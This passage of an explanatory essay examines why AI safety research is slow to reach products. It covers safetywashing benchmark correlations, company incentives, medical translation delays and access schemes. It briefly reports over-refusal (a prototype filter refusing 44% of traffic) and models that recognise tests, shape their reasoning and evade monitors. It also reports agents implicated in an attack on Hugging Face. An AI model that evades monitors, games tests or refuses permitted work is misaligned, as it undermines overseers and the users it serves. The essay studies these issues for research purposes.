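Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%.

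| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing work that people can't easily check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
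| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores on the safety benchmarks mean safer models, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Around half the benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore improve its score on a benchmark that tracks capability, such as ETHICS, by training a larger model, without using any safety research.

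The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a version of BBQ as a safety result when BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison.

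"Safetywashing" suggests that public relations and grant applications encourage researchers to present capability gains as safety progress, and that people often accept work as safety research because of who wrote it, but it doesn't measure any of these influences. Its correlations across models can't establish that capability caused the better safety scores, because developers of the most capable models may also have spent more on safety training. The finding that more capable models do worse on WMDP is almost true by definition, since the benchmark treats a model as safer when it knows less.

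*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* limits its claim to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. It excludes tests that check whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, such as those that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. The paper also warns that correlations may change as models improve, and predicts that more capable models may eventually become less sycophantic. A commenter adds that a score can correlate almost perfectly with capability and still barely change, and no company could use such a score to advertise a big advance.

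Later results differ on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, reports that more capable models generally behaved more safely. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models on physical and social harm, found that greater capability brought little or no benefit within two model families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and cites preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

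Some of this disagreement may come from small samples and scoring rules. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Two of the benchmarks appeared negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. On the headline measure of one of those two benchmarks, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models. These results don't refute *Safetywashing*, which used more models, but they are a reason to be wary of any single correlation.

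### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers can question a chatbot, but they seldom know what its users ask. Without that knowledge, even a good benchmark score is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on that subject

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a public collection of real chats, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. By the formula, the model would answer about one self-harm request and 900 sexual content requests in every 100,000 queries. Their table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The calculation doesn't account for how harmful each answer is, and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than test prompts.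 Only the company has current figures for its own traffic.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good economic reasons to keep those figures private, since detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that a plaintiff, regulator or rival could use. The organisations with the best data on harm from their products therefore have the least reason to study it in public. They give the example of Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, which covered users of Anthropic's app but not businesses that reach Claude through the API.

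The incentive is plausible, but counts of published papers don't show whether a company avoids studying a harm or studies it without publishing the results. Companies also sometimes publish unflattering data. OpenAI released an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, though only about two months after the Raine family sued the company. Once a harm is public, staying silent may hurt a company more than disclosing what it knows.

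Strauss and colleagues also object that research teams have become closely tied to product teams. Judging by the seven cases, safeguards get built through those ties. But the ties may also narrow what researchers study, since a team that depends on a product has less freedom to investigate whether the product is harmful.

Lack of access to usage data doesn't fully explain why some research fails to reach products. Anthropic trained its classifiers on computer-generated examples and text from contractors, and the 2023 sycophancy team needed only access to the models. Usage data seems to matter less for inventing a safeguard than for checking whether it works once people use it.

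### What safeguards cost a company

Checking every message makes each one more expensive to process, and holding back the answer during a check makes the user wait. Anthropic's weapons filters became much more practical once researchers had eliminated most of the computing they required. However, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra even though it says this takes significant computing power, while no company adopted RTBAS in a product even though it did little harm to usefulness in tests. Companies seem to choose between designs based on cost after they have accepted that they need a safeguard.

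Over-refusal has a similar effect. Anthropic did not ship the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but it released Claude Fable 5 with a biology filter it knew was very broad. Anthropic kept the filter and improved it in response to customers' complaints.

Competition makes it harder for one company to accept these drawbacks alone, because customers can move to a rival that avoids them. The best evidence is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and justified this by pointing to what competitors might do. But competition doesn't always stop a company from accepting the drawbacks, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the same market. Competition can even lead a company to deploy a safeguard sooner. Anthropic put a crude filter on Fable 5 partly because waiting for a better one would have delayed the product.

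Secrecy prevents safeguards from spreading between companies and hides some that already exist. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Yet Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, and OpenAI released the code for Auto-review. Companies may be more willing to share a safeguard than data on how well it works.

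### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers ask for only some kinds of safety. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), people who build software on AI models were asked about "AI safety" and talked about hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable results. Human feedback training spread quickly because it dealt with such faults. Customer demand can't explain the weapons filters, which annoy some users in order to protect people who never use the product.

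Companies may also want a safeguard and fail to make it work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how practitioners handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Awareness has grown and more companies use toolkits and guidelines, but staff still lack training and support, and the tools often don't suit the product or the way people work. These findings come mostly from interviews, and only two studies included a controlled experiment, so the review is better evidence of the obstacles practitioners face than of how to remove them.

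Lawsuits probably hastened OpenAI's protections for distressed and young users. They had less effect on other companies. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta began to allow explicit romantic role play with its chatbots after families sued Character.AI. Liability can also discourage research, because a company that investigates a harm creates documents that a court may later read.

Regulation explains few of the first deployments in the table. Anthropic introduced its weapons filters before California's frontier AI law existed, and OpenAI announced most of its protections for teenagers before the state's rules for companion chatbots took effect. But OpenAI may have expected such rules. Deng and colleagues think that even the prospect of regulation can lead companies to build up staff and procedures. They recommend rules that practitioners can carry out rather than rules that mainly produce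 paperwork.

### How long medical research takes

Whether safety research is slow depends on what it is compared with. Medicine has the best-known figure, an average of 17 years for research to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) traced that figure through 23 papers and found that few of them were comparable. Some studies measured from a grant or a discovery and others from publication, and their endpoints included guidelines, approvals and sales. Only one study measured the time to actual use in practice.

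*How long does biomedical research take?* also points out that three studies each estimated a delay of 17 years but measured different, overlapping parts of the process. One of them added up average delays from separate studies of each stage. Morris and colleagues found that one of those stages ranged from 6 to 13 years, which puts the total between 17 and 23 years.

Treatments also vary widely around the average. Drugs that dissolve blood clots went from a review of the evidence to a standard recommendation in six years. Doctors used lidocaine, another heart drug, preventively for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Speed of adoption is therefore a poor measure of success unless the treatment helps.

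Most medical findings never reach patients. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a follow-up of 101 papers that appeared in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and promised a major clinical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies from these papers in randomised trials. Five had a licensed clinical use, and only one was widely used.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined reviews covering 367 therapies. Among therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Therapies that reached these stages took a median of 5, 7 and 10 years, respectively, from the first animal study. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found a similar pattern for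 injuries studied in rodents. One study in five led to human trials, but only three of 83 drug therapies with known outcomes were clear successes.

These figures make a low transfer rate in AI safety look less unusual. Most safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences are only a few years old. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that academic research takes seven years to become a commercial product in American industry. At that pace, few of these papers would have reached a product by now.

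The comparison with drug development is imperfect, because a new drug must pass trials and win approval, while a company can retrain a classifier in under an hour and deploy it within days. Most AI safety papers also don't propose anything comparable to a therapy. On the other hand, a drug keeps working on the same human body, whereas attackers adapt to a filter and developers replace the model it protects.

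Even medicine can move much faster in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how the delay might shrink from 17 years to 17 months. OpenAI began requiring monitoring for many evaluations about five weeks after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The normal delay is therefore a reasonable excuse for a new idea, but a weak one for a method that a company already has and could install.

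The pattern in the seven cases also has some support from medicine. In the follow-up of 101 papers, those with an industry author were ten times as likely to reach human trials. Companies may have joined the most promising projects, but they could also supply the money and facilities for the next step.

### Research meant for future systems

Defenders of safety research can argue that much of it is for systems that don't exist yet, so its absence from current products is weak evidence about its value. This is a better argument than the comparison with medicine's slow pace. Human feedback training, for example, would have looked like a failure if judged by the products of 2018. Ren and colleagues give a reason to focus on future systems. If a fault will shrink as models become more capable, companies will fix it as part of their normal work. Safety researchers should therefore choose faults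 that will persist or get worse, and many of those won't trouble today's customers.

But this reply could excuse any research, including research that will never work. It becomes untestable if its defenders won't say which ability or event would make their method necessary, or if they postpone the date each time that event arrives. It is also untestable if they would take a decade without a disaster as proof that the research worked and a disaster as proof that the world needed more of it.

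Researchers could predict a fault that current models lack, state roughly how capable a model must be to show it, and propose a method for dealing with it. Others could later check whether the fault appeared, whether the method beat simpler ones, and whether developers used it. Until then, a fault that grows with capability across many models, or a method that gains an advantage as models improve, would provide weaker evidence.

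Safety researchers have chosen problems fairly well. They worried about models that recognise tests, control what they write in their reasoning, or evade monitors, and by late 2026 OpenAI had reported some form of all three. Some of the systems they were preparing for therefore now exist. Researchers working on monitors for models that can evade them can now test their methods on Astra, if OpenAI gives them access, and can no longer put off judging whether those methods work.

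Methods have a more mixed record. Sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning became useful within a year, but newer models write less reasoning for them to read. A method can therefore arrive too late as well as too early, which is a reason to test it on the most capable models available instead of waiting for the systems it was designed for.

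### Attempts to close the gap

Paid testing by independent organisations has the clearest results so far. Apollo Research's attacks helped Anthropic cut the miss rate of Claude Code's automated approval from 12% to 7%. Apollo could improve a product it didn't own because Anthropic had the authority to act on its findings. But this arrangement depends on a company wanting the testing and paying for it.

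Start-ups have tried to build products around safety ideas. Ought, which employed both researchers and product staff, built a research assistant called Elicit to test whether an AI system that works in visible steps could be both useful and easier to trust. It also released a tool for inspecting those steps. The work revealed practical problems that a laboratory study might have missed, such as users who wanted quick answers more than an explanation of how the system reached them. It is still unclear whether the approach made AI safer. Alygn, which wants to connect laboratories with ordinary organisations, is still building its services.

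Open-source tools such as NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard let a small company add filters without designing them. Nobody has published good figures on how many small companies do this, or whether they configure the tools properly. Li and colleagues found through interviews that benchmark developers do not always hear how their tools perform after release, and recommend more direct communication between academic and industry researchers. Deng and colleagues want researchers to study how a company uses a tool day to day over a long period, which would reveal more than counting downloads.

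So far, access schemes such as those OpenAI arranged for the UK's AI Security Institute and for METR and Redwood Research have been small and negotiated case by case. Strauss and colleagues propose a permanent system in which companies running high-risk applications would supply privacy-protected records of use, technical logs and details of each model version. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

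Much of the software for recording this information already exists. Persuading companies to share the information is harder, so the proposal includes some legal protection for those that take part. Banks get similar protection when they report suspicious transactions. But protection that is too broad could weaken the pressure that lawsuits put on companies.
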